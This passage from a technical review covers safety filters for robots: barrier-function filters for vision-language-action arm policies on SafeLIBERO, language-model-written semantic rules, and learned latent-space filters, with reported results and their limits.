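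The calculation takes longer with smaller cubes. A workspace 2.4 meters on each side contains 13.8 million 1 cm cubes, and one calculation took 262 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. With 3 cm cubes it took 6.5 milliseconds, but cubes of that size can close off narrow gaps. VLPSA therefore uses 3 cm cubes for the whole workspace and 1 cm cubes for the 50 cm region around the task, and the combined calculation took 8.5 milliseconds.

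On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1 to 91.2 percent. AEGIS reached 73.0 percent in the same test, so about three times as many of its episodes had a collision. Much of the difference came from the points VLPSA uses to represent held objects. When Wilkinson and colleagues removed those points, VLPSA's figure fell to 76.7 percent.

Yet VLPSA completed 52.1 percent of tasks safely, compared with 54.4 percent for AEGIS, a difference within the margin of error. VLPSA did much better in the Long suite, with 50.2 percent against 26.0, and worse in Goal and Object. In some failures, the policy tried to reach an object that the filter prevented it from touching. In others, the arm needed a long detour that the policy did not plan.

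These simulations used noiseless sensor data, so the 91.2 percent figure does not account for real sensor errors. Collisions still occurred when an obstacle was hidden from every camera or a held object slipped in the gripper. Others occurred because the simulator's invisible collision shapes can be larger than the objects they represent.

On a real arm, Wilkinson and colleagues used two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. The policy proposed new motions 10 times a second, the software updated the map and $h$ 40 times a second, and the filter ran 150 times a second. Between map updates, a hazard moving at 50 mm/s travels 1.25 mm and a hand moving at 0.50 m/s travels 12.5 mm, not counting the delay from sensing and computation.

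The software also has to remove the robot from its own map, or the arm would try to avoid itself. It does this by ignoring sensor readings close to the arm's surface, so it could miss an obstacle that is already that close when the robot starts. In one trial, a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way while the arm moved a banana into a bowl. The arm completed the task twice, and $h$ stayed positive throughout. The paper gives no collision rate for the real robot.

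In *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026), a filter protects the whole arm and the held object, and represents each item in the scene by its own smooth shape instead of using a grid. The system reconstructs the scene once, at the start. In 97.38 percent of SafeLIBERO episodes, no object outside the task moved by more than 10 mm, and in 59.38 percent the robot also completed its task. The filter's guarantee doesn't cover the moment of grasping, because the newly held object may already be too close to something else.

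### Reading the target from the policy

A filter that treats the whole scene as an obstacle still needs a way to identify the object the robot should touch. This target changes during a task, for example from the cup to the shelf and then to the next object. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present KNOWS, a filter that reads the current target from the VLA itself.

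Many VLAs are transformers, networks that contain hundreds of small units called *attention heads*. Each head calculates how strongly one part of the network's data should influence another. In π0.5, one head consistently gave the most weight to the part of the image that showed the object the arm was approaching. The researchers identified this head from four recorded episodes and used it for all the other tasks.

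At every control step, KNOWS finds all movable objects in the image and updates the centers of their ellipsoids. It adds up the head's weight on each object over recent images and divides the total by the object's size in the image, because larger objects would otherwise score higher. The object with the highest score is the target, and all others are obstacles. If the top two scores are too close, the filter treats every object as an obstacle. If the QP has no solution, the arm stops.

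Park, Zhang and colleagues added scenarios to SafeLIBERO in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They compared KNOWS with a filter that received one obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it, so the position was out of date once the obstacle moved. Averaged over the four suites, collisions occurred in 76 percent of episodes without a filter, 71 percent with the fixed position and 27 percent with KNOWS. The robot completed the task safely in 21, 26 and 56 percent of episodes, respectively.

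With stationary obstacles, the fixed estimate had collisions in 21 percent of episodes, compared with 27 percent for KNOWS. The gap was largest in the Long suite with an obstacle in the arm's path, where the rates were 14.0 percent for the fixed estimate and 39.5 percent for KNOWS. The fixed estimate had an advantage in this comparison because it came from the simulator and contained no perception error.

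Reading the attention head takes 0.8 milliseconds, but finding and tracking the objects and solving the QP bring the total to 49.3 milliseconds. At 20 Hz, the filter has 50 milliseconds per cycle, so it barely keeps up even on a workstation with two high-end graphics cards. Like AEGIS, it guards only the gripper.

More fundamentally, KNOWS's filter depends on the policy it is supposed to check. If the policy mistakes a knife for the requested spoon and reaches for it, the attention head will probably point to the knife, and KNOWS will then exempt the knife from the barrier. AEGIS uses a separate vision-language model, which can also make mistakes but is less likely to make the same ones as the policy. A designer could use the attention head to follow the target and a separate model to check that the target matches the instruction.

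### Fewer collisions, more unfinished tasks

The table compares the filters on SafeLIBERO with stationary obstacles. The figures for KNOWS are averages over its eight groups of static tests, and those for AEGIS come from Agarwal.

| Filter | Protected parts | Obstacles | No collision | Task completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Gripper | One, located at the start | 69% | 50% |
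| Agarwal's filter | Gripper, wrist, forearm | One, tracked | 73% | 52% |
| KNOWS | Gripper | All except the target, tracked | 73% | 57% |
| VLPSA | Whole arm, held object | All occupied space | 91% | 52% |
| WBAG | Whole arm, held object | All objects outside the task, located at the start | 97% | 59% |

The papers define collisions differently, so small differences in their results mean little. WBAG, for example, allows a displacement of 10 mm, while Agarwal counts anything over 1 mm as a collision. The papers also differ in perception. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) tests another filter on SafeLIBERO with obstacle positions taken from the simulator, so its results exclude perception errors.

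Protecting the whole arm and the held object prevents many more collisions, but the share of tasks completed safely remains between 50 and 59 percent. Many episodes that would have ended in a collision now end with the task unfinished. In Agarwal's static tests, the robot avoided the obstacle but failed the task in 1.5 percent of episodes without a filter and in 21.9 percent with a filter that used five ellipsoids to protect the arm.

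## Turning commonsense rules into motion limits

The filters in the SafeLIBERO comparison prevent collisions, but they would still let an arm carry a full cup over an open laptop. To prevent this, the filter needs a rule such as "no water above the laptop", written as a function of the arm's position. A home contains too many combinations of objects for a designer to write every rule, so several research groups have a language model write them.

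### From a scene to a list of rules

The semantic filter by Brunke and colleagues starts from a labeled 3D map. A depth camera takes 50 to 200 pictures of the scene, and software divides each picture into segments. A network called CLIP computes a list of numbers for each segment, which the software can compare with similar lists for words. The software merges segments from different pictures into one object, with one cloud of points, if they match in position and in their CLIP numbers. It then gives each object the closest name from a fixed list of categories, so an object that is missing from the list gets a wrong name.

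The software sends the labels to a language model. Each request contains a description of the scene, the object in the robot's hand and one nearby object, along with a question about a single relationship, such as whether it is unsafe to hold a cup of water above a laptop. There are 12 relationships, including *above*, *under* and *around*. The software asks each question several times and keeps the majority answer. It also asks whether the arm should be cautious near each object and whether the hand may rotate freely. For a cup of water near a laptop, the space above the laptop is forbidden, the arm should be cautious near it, and the hand should not rotate freely.

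Brunke and colleagues also ran the arm on a table with 17 objects. With 12 relationships per object, the language model has to answer 204 questions, not counting repeats, and a new set when the robot picks up something else. It doesn't have to run as fast as the filter, though, because only what the robot carries moves in these scenes.

A majority vote removes only random errors. If the model gives a wrong answer 10 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong with probability

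$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%.$$

If it usually gives the same wrong answer about a particular pair of objects, the vote will confirm the error.

### From a rule to a region

To turn "above the laptop" into a region, the software copies the laptop's points and moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach. It then fits a superquadric, a smooth shape that can range from an ellipsoid to a rounded box, around both sets of points. This forms a column that rises from the laptop through the whole workspace. The keyboard and the screen get separate shapes because one shape around an open laptop would enclose a lot of empty space.

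A superquadric comes with a function $g$ that equals 1 on its surface and is larger outside, so the control barrier function (CBF) is $h = g - 1$. For a plain round column of radius $a$, with the hand at a distance $x$ from its axis, this is

$$h = \left(\frac{x}{a}\right)^2 - 1.$$

The function constrains the position of the hand, represented as a point. To keep the whole cup out of the column, a designer has to widen the column by the size of the cup.

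The rules then enter the quadratic program (QP) that corrects the joint velocities $u$:

$$\min_u\ \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 + w\,L_{\text{rot}}(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh_i}{dt} \ge -\alpha_i(h_i)\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The spatial rule about the laptop adds one function $h_i$ to the QP. It is a strict constraint, like those for collisions, contact between parts of the arm, and joint limits. If the arm model is correct and the QP has a solution, the hand stays out of the column whatever the policy commands.

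A caution rule leaves the forbidden region as it is and changes $\alpha_i$, which determines how fast the hand may approach. Brunke and colleagues demonstrated this with $\alpha(h) = h^2$ for normal motion and $\alpha(h) = \tfrac14 h^2$ for cautious motion. In this demonstration they set the level of caution by hand, so that they could compare the two on the same region. For the round column, the condition limits the approach speed to

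$$v \le \frac{a^2}{2x}\,\alpha(h).$$

If the column has a radius of 15 cm and the hand is 15 cm from its surface, the speed limit is 34 cm/s normally and 8 cm/s with caution. At 5 cm from the surface, the limits are 3.4 and 0.9 cm/s. The hand can reach the same places with or without caution, but with caution it takes four times as long.

The orientation rule adds a penalty, $w\,L_{\text{rot}}$, to the quantity that the QP minimizes, which discourages tilting and fast rotation without forbidding them. Brunke and colleagues chose a penalty because a strict limit would make the QP more likely to have no solution. In tests among books, the hand's median rotation speed was 75 percent lower when it held a cup of water than when it held a dry sponge.

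But a penalty doesn't set a maximum tilt. Suppose the policy keeps commanding a tilt at the rate $\omega$. For a single axis, the penalty pulls the cup upright more strongly as the tilt grows, and the cup comes to rest where the pull balances the command, at the angle

$$\theta = \frac{\omega}{w\,\Delta t},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between updates. A command three times as fast therefore leads to three times the tilt. If the designer has tuned $w$ so that a slow command leaves the cup at 7 degrees, a faster one can take it to 21 degrees, and the kettle discussed earlier spills at 14. The kettle's barrier function, the spill angle minus the tilt, would hold for any command as long as the QP has a solution.

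### What the arm did

In remote-control tests, Brunke and colleagues tried eight combinations of scene and held object. The geometric filter alone prevented all violations in three of them: a dry sponge among books, an empty hand near a laptop and books, and a cup of water near balloons and a paper towel. The table shows the average share of time the arm broke any rule in the other five.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
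|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Cup of water | 70.37% | 64.98% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Cup of water | 59.40% | 41.90% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Lit candle | 65.21% | 51.33% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Lit candle | 50.33% | 49.89% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Knife | 49.07% | 30.85% | 0% |

The geometric filter made almost no difference when the arm carried a candle near balloons, presumably because the danger was the flame and the arm seldom came close to touching anything. Results varied a lot between runs, and the geometric filter's figure for water near the laptop has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

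In the kitchen tests with learned policies, the filter kept the arm from putting a metal cup into a microwave or a pressurized spray can on a stove. In a small study of people steering the arm to collect training data, the filter reduced the share of time the arm spent violating the limits from 5 percent to zero. People completed 132 bottle transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it.

The zeros in the table count only violations of the language model's own rules, so they would remain zero even if the model had missed a rule. An unnecessary rule distorts the comparison in the opposite direction by adding violations to the runs without the semantic filter. The geometric filter's 41.90 percent therefore does not measure how often the laptop was in danger.

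### Missing rules and unnecessary ones

In a separate test of rule quality, Brunke and colleagues wrote down the correct rules for a set of objects and scenes, just over 50 in total, and compared them with GPT-4o's. *Recall* is the share of the correct rules that GPT-4o found, and *precision* is the share of its rules that were correct. When GPT-4o had to produce the whole list in one answer, recall was 78 percent and precision was 29 percent. When it answered one question at a time, recall was 99 percent and precision was 60 percent.

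At these rates, for a scene that needs 50 rules, the single request would produce 39 of them and about 95 unnecessary ones. The separate questions would produce nearly all 50 and about 33 unnecessary ones. Results in a new kitchen could well be worse, because Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt on these examples until they were satisfied with the accuracy.

Each unnecessary rule restricts the arm's motion. A column above a harmless book forces the arm to go around it, and a few such columns on a crowded table can block every path. An *around* rule blocks more space. Adding a 10 cm border to an object 20 cm square blocks a 40 cm square, which is four times the object's area. If the object is the tray where the cup should go, the task becomes impossible. Unnecessary caution rules only slow the arm down.

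People also discover unnecessary rules more easily than missing ones. An unnecessary rule causes a detour or stalls the arm, and somebody can then delete it, whereas a missing rule has no visible effect until the water spills. High recall therefore seems preferable, at least as long as the robot stays useful enough that its owner leaves the filter on.

One difficulty is deciding how much of the mathematics to leave to the language model. Brunke and colleagues let it choose only from fixed options and use ordinary software to build the barrier function. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, take a similar approach, using a language model to describe the safe set and conventional calculations for the rest. They do this because language models are unreliable at writing barrier functions, and because many barrier functions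 can describe the same safe set yet produce very different motion. They tested their method only on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* instead feeds the sentence describing the constraint directly into a learned filter, with no intermediate written rule that a person could inspect.

### Rules from a person

Some rules depend on what a particular person wants, and no model could infer them from the objects. For example, a person may want the robot to avoid a rug because it is expensive, or a mat because somebody is exercising on it. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, let a person give a wheeled robot such rules while it drives.

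After an instruction such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", a vision-language model called OWLv2 draws a box around the matching part of the camera image. The software uses depth readings to project the box onto the floor and adds the result to the forbidden area. It then updates the Hamilton-Jacobi value function $V$, starting from the previous $V$ because recomputing it from scratch would take too long. Most of the previous values are still correct, since a new forbidden area affects only the states from which the robot might drive into it. The grid used to compute $V$ also stays small because the robot model has only three variables, two for position and one for heading.

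In one test the update still took 3 seconds, long enough for the simulated robot to travel 3 meters at its top speed of 1 m/s. After 6, 9 or 12 seconds of driving, Santos and colleagues told the robot to avoid a floor mat. When the instruction came at 12 seconds, it was too late to avoid the mat completely, and the filter could only steer the robot off it as fast as possible.

The wording of the instruction also affected the size of the forbidden area that the software inferred. In a simulated home gym, the inferred area was 0.83 times the true area with "floormat and weights". With "exercise station", it was 4.04 times the true area and covered most of the room. Even in the first case, where the sizes were similar, the inferred and true areas overlapped rather poorly, partly because the software ignores distant parts of the image. The software only adds to the forbidden area, so a false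 detection would remain there for the rest of the run.

The filter kept the robot within the instruction in all three quantitative tests, two in simulation and one on a real robot near caution tape. It was active between 24 and 62 percent of the time. On the real robot, the trip took 26 seconds, compared with 18 for a planner that cut through the taped area. A planner given the same forbidden area but no filter failed all three tests, so telling the planner about a rule was not enough. In one simulated home, the robot without the filter slowed down in front of the rug, found no other way, and drove over it. These were individual demonstrations, so they give little evidence of how often the method would fail.

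*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) extends the idea to instructions that aren't about forbidden areas. GPT-4o converts each instruction into a short specification with five fields: the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning rate. "Keep 0.25 m away from cars" gives the object and the buffer distance. For vaguer instructions, such as "be quiet around the bed", GPT-4o has to choose the numbers itself.

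The software then converts the specification into a safety margin. For the bed, the margin is roughly

$$\ell = \max\big(d,\ v_{\max} - v\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the area around the bed, counted as negative inside it, and $v$ is the robot's speed. The margin is positive if the robot is outside the area or below the speed limit, so it may drive past the bed slowly or go around it at full speed.

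Because new rules can arrive at any time, Feng and colleagues use a predictive filter, which needs no value function prepared in advance. At each step it tries 50 random command sequences, twice, and keeps the one with the largest worst-case margin. If the future after the nominal command looks safe enough, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise it uses the safest sequence it found. A second version looks for a command close to the nominal one instead of switching abruptly. This takes 10 milliseconds instead of 2, but the robot drives more smoothly when the rule concerns speed. Random search can miss a safe sequence, so the researchers claim no formal guarantee, but they point out that the robot can always stop within a few steps.

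They tested the filter in 12 simulated environments, five times per instruction:

| Instruction | Runs | Rule kept, geometric filter | Rule kept, language filter | Goal reached with rule kept, language filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't go beneath something | 25 | 80% | 100% | 92% |
| Keep a distance | 10 | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Slow down near something | 30 | 17% | 93% | 90% |
| Two rules at once | 15 | 33% | 93% | 73% |
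| Vague warning, such as "Fruits can fall from the trees" | 10 | 0% | 100% | 60% |

With vague warnings, the robot always followed the rule but failed to reach the goal in 40 percent of runs. In half of these failures, the software had marked too large an area as forbidden. In the other half, the filter kept overriding the planner even though a path existed. Unnecessary rules cause the same tradeoff between safety and freedom of motion for the arm.

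The way the forbidden area was drawn also made a difference. Feng and colleagues trace the object's outline, which leaves more of the floor free than the box Santos and colleagues draw around it. When the instruction was to avoid something, such as rugs or a swimming pool, Feng and colleagues' filter kept the rule in every run, and 5 percent of runs timed out because the forbidden area was too large. With Santos and colleagues' method, the robot kept the rule in 70 percent of runs, and 45 percent timed out for the same reason.

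GPT-4o produced a correct specification in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user to clarify in the other 8. It never produced a wrong one, but the attempts covered only 12 different instructions, and the simulated sensors and position estimates were free of noise. On a real robot in a cluttered office, the filter enforced "Don't go under the standing desk" despite noisy depth readings, but this was again a single demonstration.

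### Rules from what the camera sees

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, in which a vision-language model writes rules from camera images as the robot drives, so a person doesn't have to notice a hazard and give an instruction about it. The model names the relevant objects and attaches one of four operators to each. *On* marks a surface the robot may use, such as a sidewalk, and *near* marks an object itself as an obstacle, such as a desk. *Around* also forbids the floor surrounding an object, such as a wet floor sign, and *between* forbids the gaps between objects, such as traffic cones in a line. Software finds these regions in the image and projects them onto a map of the floor. The barrier function is the robot's distance to the edge of the safe area.

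Ravichandran and colleagues ran 60 trials in a simulated warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of them, the planner's route went somewhere the robot shouldn't go, such as through a line of cones. In the other half, the route was acceptable and the filter had to let the robot pass.

| Source of the rules | Correct outcome | Forbidden route prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied correctly by the researchers | 98.3% | 96.6% |
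| Written from camera images during the run (CORE) | 95.0% | 93.3% |
| Written by a language model before the run | 55.0% | 16.6% |
| None, geometric filter only | 50.0% | 0% |

A language model wrote the pre-run rules from the same instructions about hazards, but without seeing the scene. Rules such as "avoid hazard indicators" were too general to be very useful. A list of rules written at the factory may have the same weakness.

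CORE failed in 3.3 percent of trials because the rules were wrong and in 1.7 percent because the software put a region in the wrong place. No failures came from the barrier filter breaking a rule. On a real four-legged robot, 86.6 percent of 30 trials had the correct outcome, and most failures came from misplaced or undetected objects. The control theory is the most reliable part of such a system, so a builder with limited time should spend it on the rules and perception.

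In one failed hospital trial, the vision-language model listed a trash can and a table as obstacles but left out a wet floor sign visible in the same image. It listed the sign in the other four trials of this task. A robot that has behaved correctly several times in the same corridor can therefore still miss the hazard on the next trip.

Accuracy and speed differ greatly between models. On 100 test images, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters identified 91 percent of the safe regions and 85 percent of the unsafe ones, taking 4.1 seconds per image. Qwen3-VL with 30 billion parameters identified 77 and 73 percent, taking 26.6 seconds. Without written reasoning, Gemma's figures fell to 61 and 77 percent. These are small models that can run on or near a robot, and newer ones would probably do better.

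Using several images of the same scene can make up for some errors. Ravichandran and colleagues assume that the model detects an unsafe region in at least 75 percent of images and that the robot, at 0.35 m/s, gets three images as it approaches from 4 meters away. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the region in all three is at most $0.25^3$, or 1.6 percent. From a more careful version of this calculation, they conclude that at least 90 percent of trips are safe. However, if the model misses a sign because of the lighting, it may well miss it in the next image too. They note that if the errors all occur in the same situations, the figure drops to 75 percent. The calculation also assumes about 3 seconds per image, but the average in their tests was 4.4 seconds, which leaves time for only two images.

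CORE's guarantee also requires that a new rule never makes the robot's current position unsafe. A robot arm can easily violate this assumption, because rules about water start to apply when the hand closes on the cup. If the cup stands on a shelf above the laptop, the hand is already inside the forbidden column when the rule begins, so $h$ is negative. The usual barrier condition then requires $h$ to rise. The function $h^2$ from the caution rule would let $h$ fall further, because it is positive on both sides of zero. A designer can instead use $h|h|$, which equals $h^2$ for positive $h$ but is negative for negative $h$.

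### Risk as a matter of degree

All the rules so far either apply or don't. In *CRA*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that risk varies continuously. A person carrying a steaming pot is more dangerous to run into than the same person with empty hands, but a rule about people applies equally to both.

CRA (short for continuous risk assessment) builds on a filter for a four-legged robot by Yang, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAGE*. That filter surrounds every obstacle with a field that pushes the robot away, and the push is stronger for people than for furniture. Yang and colleagues set the strengths by hand for each class of object. CRA calculates them from camera images and laser readings, using four kinds of risk:

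- *Kinetic risk* is the energy of a collision, $\tfrac12 mv^2$. A network estimates the mass $m$ from the object's appearance and size.
- *Potential risk* is the energy of a fall, $mg\,\Delta h$, where $\Delta h$ is the difference in height.
- *Contact risk* depends on how sharp the object's outline is, with a separate detector for exposed blades.
- *Thermal risk* depends on visible steam, smoke or flames.

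For each kind, the software multiplies the severity by a score for how close the object's path comes to the robot's route. This gives four numbers $r_f$ between 0 and 1, which it combines into

$$\phi = 1 - \prod_f (1 - r_f).$$

Several moderate risks can therefore add up to a high score. The strength of the push is $b = 0.5 + 1.2\phi$. Close to an obstacle's surface, the barrier condition limits the approach speed to about $\gamma h / b$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. For the same $h$, raising the score from 0 to 1 reduces the permitted speed by a factor of 3.4. CRA is thus a graded version of the caution rule. It can make the robot keep its distance from a steaming pot, but it has no equivalent of the column above the laptop.

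In a simulated restaurant, the robot made a wider detour around a person with a steaming pot than it did with Safe-SAGE. It also went around a shallow hole in the floor that it fell into with Safe-SAGE. The researchers had tilted the laser scanner down by 17 degrees so that it could detect the bottom of the hole.

The scores varied less than one might hope. Zheng and colleagues compared images of 50 sharp objects and 50 blunt ones, holding the other risks constant. The sharp objects scored 0.709 on average and the blunt ones 0.576, which makes the push 13 percent stronger for the sharp objects. When the robot passed the same stationary obstacle at 0.8 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s, its kinetic energy was 16 times as high, but the score rose only from 0.449 to 0.463 and the push by less than 2 percent.

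One reason may be the default value for missing evidence. The software uses 0.25 for any of the four risks it can't estimate, so an object with no evidence for any of them scores $1 - 0.75^4 = 0.68$. This is cautious, but it scores an unknown object almost as high as the average knife or pair of scissors and leaves little room to score real dangers higher. A hot pan without visible steam would also get at most the default thermal risk, because a color camera can't measure temperature, which is also why the one in the wax experiment couldn't show when the wax was overheating. Zheng and colleagues ran all their navigation tests in simulation and give no collision or success rates.

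## Learning a filter for hazards without a formula

A designer can write a formula for a kettle's spill angle based on its shape and how full it is. Whether candy falls out of an open bag depends on how the bag folds, where the gripper holds it and how the contents slide, and nobody has a usable equation for that. But spilled candy is easy to recognize in a picture, as is a torn cloth or a toppled vase, so a latent safety filter learns from labeled pictures which scenes count as failures. It also learns from recordings how a scene changes when the robot moves.

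### From recordings to an override

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy built such a filter for an arm that lifts an open bag of Skittles, in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They went through five steps:

1. They recorded 1,300 runs with two cameras. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, lifted the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled candy in 150.
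2. They trained a *world model*, a network that predicts what the cameras will show after a given motion. It works on the *latent state* $z$, a list of numbers that an existing image network computes from the pictures.
3. They labeled the pictures that showed spilled candy and trained a classifier $\ell(z)$, which is positive for safe scenes and negative for failures.
4. They used reinforcement learning to train a value function $V$ and a safety policy that looks for the action with the highest value.
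5. While the robot runs, the world model predicts the latent state that the nominal command would produce. If $V$ is above 0.3 there, the filter passes the command. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

The value function follows the usual Hamilton-Jacobi update with a discount on later steps, using $\ell(z)$ as the safety margin and the world model in place of the equations of motion. The latent state has far too many dimensions for a grid, so one network estimates $V$ and another chooses the action. Both learn from the world model's predictions, so training them doesn't require the arm to spill more candy.

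The classifier alone would react too late. In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it was allowed to touch and tilt but not knock over. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they were down.

Over 50 runs of this task, the filter reduced the share of runs in which a block fell, from 36 to 20 percent, and the arm completed the task in the remaining 80 percent. Nakamura and colleagues compared it with SQRL, which estimates the risk of a future violation and overrides the policy when that risk exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.1, blocks fell in 28 percent of runs. Lowering the limit to 0.05 reduced this to 22 percent, but the arm left the task unfinished in another 70 percent of runs.

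For the real arm, the researchers trained a deliberately poor policy by demonstrating lifts from the closed end of a bag whose opening they had sealed. With an open bag, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four only a single Skittle fell out. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 percent of the time. A good policy lost one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not impair it. When a person steered the arm, the filter blocked a sharp pull on the closed end, slowed side-to-side swings, and did not interfere with a lift by the open end.

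The filter learned from red Skittles bags on a wooden table, but it also prevented spills with green and purple bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer, probably because the image network recognizes any candy bag but the world model has learned how only one kind moves.

### A barrier in the learned space

The learned function can also be a barrier. Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, trained one for a seven-joint arm. Their latent state summarizes joint angles and hand position instead of pictures, and the hazard is an ordinary collision. Each planned step may use up at most a fraction $\alpha\,\Delta t$ of the learned barrier $B$. If the next step $z_{\text{nom}}$ would use up more, the software moves it up the slope of $B$:

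$$z_{\text{safe}} = z_{\text{nom}} + \frac{B_{\text{target}} - B(z_{\text{nom}})}{\|\nabla B\|^2}\,\nabla B,$$

where $B_{\text{target}}$ is the lowest value that the limit allows. This is exact only if $B$ is straight over the distance of the correction.

With the learned barrier and one fixed obstacle, 75.6 percent of plans reached the target without a collision. The best of 35 versions that used a safe-or-unsafe classifier instead achieved 63.6 percent. With random obstacles, the barrier's success rate fell to 33.0 percent. Ravula and Ramesh trace this drop to their training data, which came from a planner that ignored obstacles. Once the barrier corrects the planner, the arm passes through states missing from those data. Any learned filter can have this problem, because its corrections change which states the robot visits.

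### One filter for many rules

A value function covers only the failures labeled in its training data, so the Skittles filter would need new training before it could protect a vase. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai trained a single filter that takes the rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the wine bottle".

The sentence, the camera images and the arm's own measurements go into the vision-language part of π0.5, the policy from the SafeLIBERO tests. This part returns 968 lists of 2,048 numbers, which the software averages into one list. The filter uses this average to estimate the value of the nominal command, so the same scene can get a different value when the sentence changes. If the value is too low, the software tries up to 200 other commands and picks the acceptable one closest to the original.

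The training labels came from distances in the simulator, so these tests don't include spills or tears. Tabbara and colleagues had considered using vision-language models for labeling and tested eleven of them on 500 pictures, half of which showed a violation. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56.4 percent of the violations. Two others labeled every picture safe.

The researchers ran 50 simulated scenes per task. The controller did not take the rule into account, and in the stacking tasks it always reached for a wrong block first.

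| Task | Measure | No filter | One filter for all rules | One filter per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block | Hit a forbidden object | 76% | 46% | 56% |
| | Block delivered | 100% | 40% | 54% |
| Wipe a table | Hit a forbidden object | 84% | 72% | 58% |
| | Dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Stack three blocks | Only correct blocks grasped | 0% | 80% | 74% |
| | Stack completed | 0% | 52% | 34% |
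| Stack four blocks | Only correct blocks grasped | 0% | 64% | 50% |
| | Stack completed | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The shared filter matches the separate ones fairly well, but neither kind is reliable enough for avoiding objects. Poor vision only partly explains this, because the arm still hit a forbidden object in 46 percent of the block-moving runs and 48 percent of the wiping runs when the shared filter received exact object positions from the simulator.

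To test the filter on unseen rules, the researchers put two objects in each scene, named one of them in the rule, and drove the arm toward each in turn. A good filter would keep the arm away from the named object and let it reach the other. With familiar objects in the block-moving task, the arm hit the named object in 26 percent of runs and touched the other in 74 percent. With new objects, such as a moka pot, the rates were 52 and 60 percent, so the filter hardly distinguished between the two objects. In the wiping task, the rates were 38 and 56 percent with familiar objects and 56 and 70 percent with new ones.

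New colors were easier. With three blocks, the arm grasped only correct blocks in 82 percent of runs, about the same as before, but with four blocks the figure fell from 64 to 44 percent. When the blocks differed in shape rather than color, the figure was 62 percent. All of these rules kept the form "avoid the…" or "grasp the…", so the results give no reason to expect the filter to follow a new kind of rule, such as "don't tilt the tray".

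The filter is also slow. Choosing among the sampled commands takes about 220 milliseconds, but the arm needs a command every 50 milliseconds. The simulator paused while the filter ran, which a real arm can't do. Executing the safety policy's action directly takes 43 milliseconds, but the arm then completed fewer stacks.

### What the calculation is about

When engineers compute $V$ from correct equations of motion, a positive value means that the robot can avoid failure. In a latent filter, a positive value means that the world model predicts a way to avoid what the classifier labels as failure. Errors in the world model, the classifier or the learned value can each give $V$ the wrong sign.

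The world model's training data may not include a particular failure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that never entered a certain forbidden area in the training recordings. The world model predicted that if the car drove into that area, it would jump to a safe spot elsewhere. A filter trained on such predictions would let the car drive in.

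The latent state may also leave out a detail that matters for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can have the same latent state, so the filter has to treat them alike. For the opaque bottle of rice, the remedy was another sensor. If the images contain the detail but the network discards it, the designer can use the safety labels while training the world model, or train a second image network on the labels alone. Nakamura and colleagues instead trained their Skittles classifier on top of a finished world model, whose training had not favored keeping details that matter only for safety.

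### Measuring what the model doesn't know

Researchers have responded by estimating when the world model is wrong. Several methods use *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to set a limit for the next one. Suppose a designer has measured the prediction error in 99 test runs and wants a limit that the next run's error will exceed at most 5 percent of the time. The designer sorts the errors and takes the 95th smallest as the limit. The next error exceeds it only if it is among the five largest of all 100. The chance of that is 5 percent if the 100 errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Beyond exchangeability, the method needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

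Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure their disagreement $u$, which tends to be large where data are scarce. Conformal prediction sets a limit $\epsilon$, and the filter treats anything above it as a failure by replacing the margin $\ell(z)$ with

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The value function then steers the robot away from both known failures and unfamiliar situations.

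In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41 percent of runs without a filter, 30 percent with the earlier latent filter and 20 percent with the new one. The new filter overrode the policy 38 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the earlier one. The new filter's conformal limit ensures that it rarely flags familiar motions as unfamiliar, but doesn't limit how often it lets unfamiliar motions pass.

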